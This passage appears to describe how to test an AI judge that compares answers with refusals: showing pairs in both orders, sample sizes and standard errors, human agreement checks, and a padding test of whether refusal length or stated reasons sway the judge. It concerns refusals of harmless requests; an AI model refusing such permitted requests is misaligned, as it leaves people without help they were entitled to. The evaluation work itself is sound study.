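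The judge should see each pair in both orders. With 400 pairs of each kind, the standard error of a score like Soumik's is at most 0.05, small enough to distinguish −0.12 from zero. Three people should also judge at least 100 pairs of each kind, so the developer can count how often the judge's verdict differs from the majority's.

Finally, the developer can pair the one-line refusals with the same answers to harmless requests that the long refusals faced. If the judge chooses the answer over a long refusal 80 per cent of the time and over a one-line refusal 95 per cent of the time, its choices depend partly on the refusal's length or the reasons it gives. Replacing the reasons with padding of the same length would show whether the length or the reasons made the difference.
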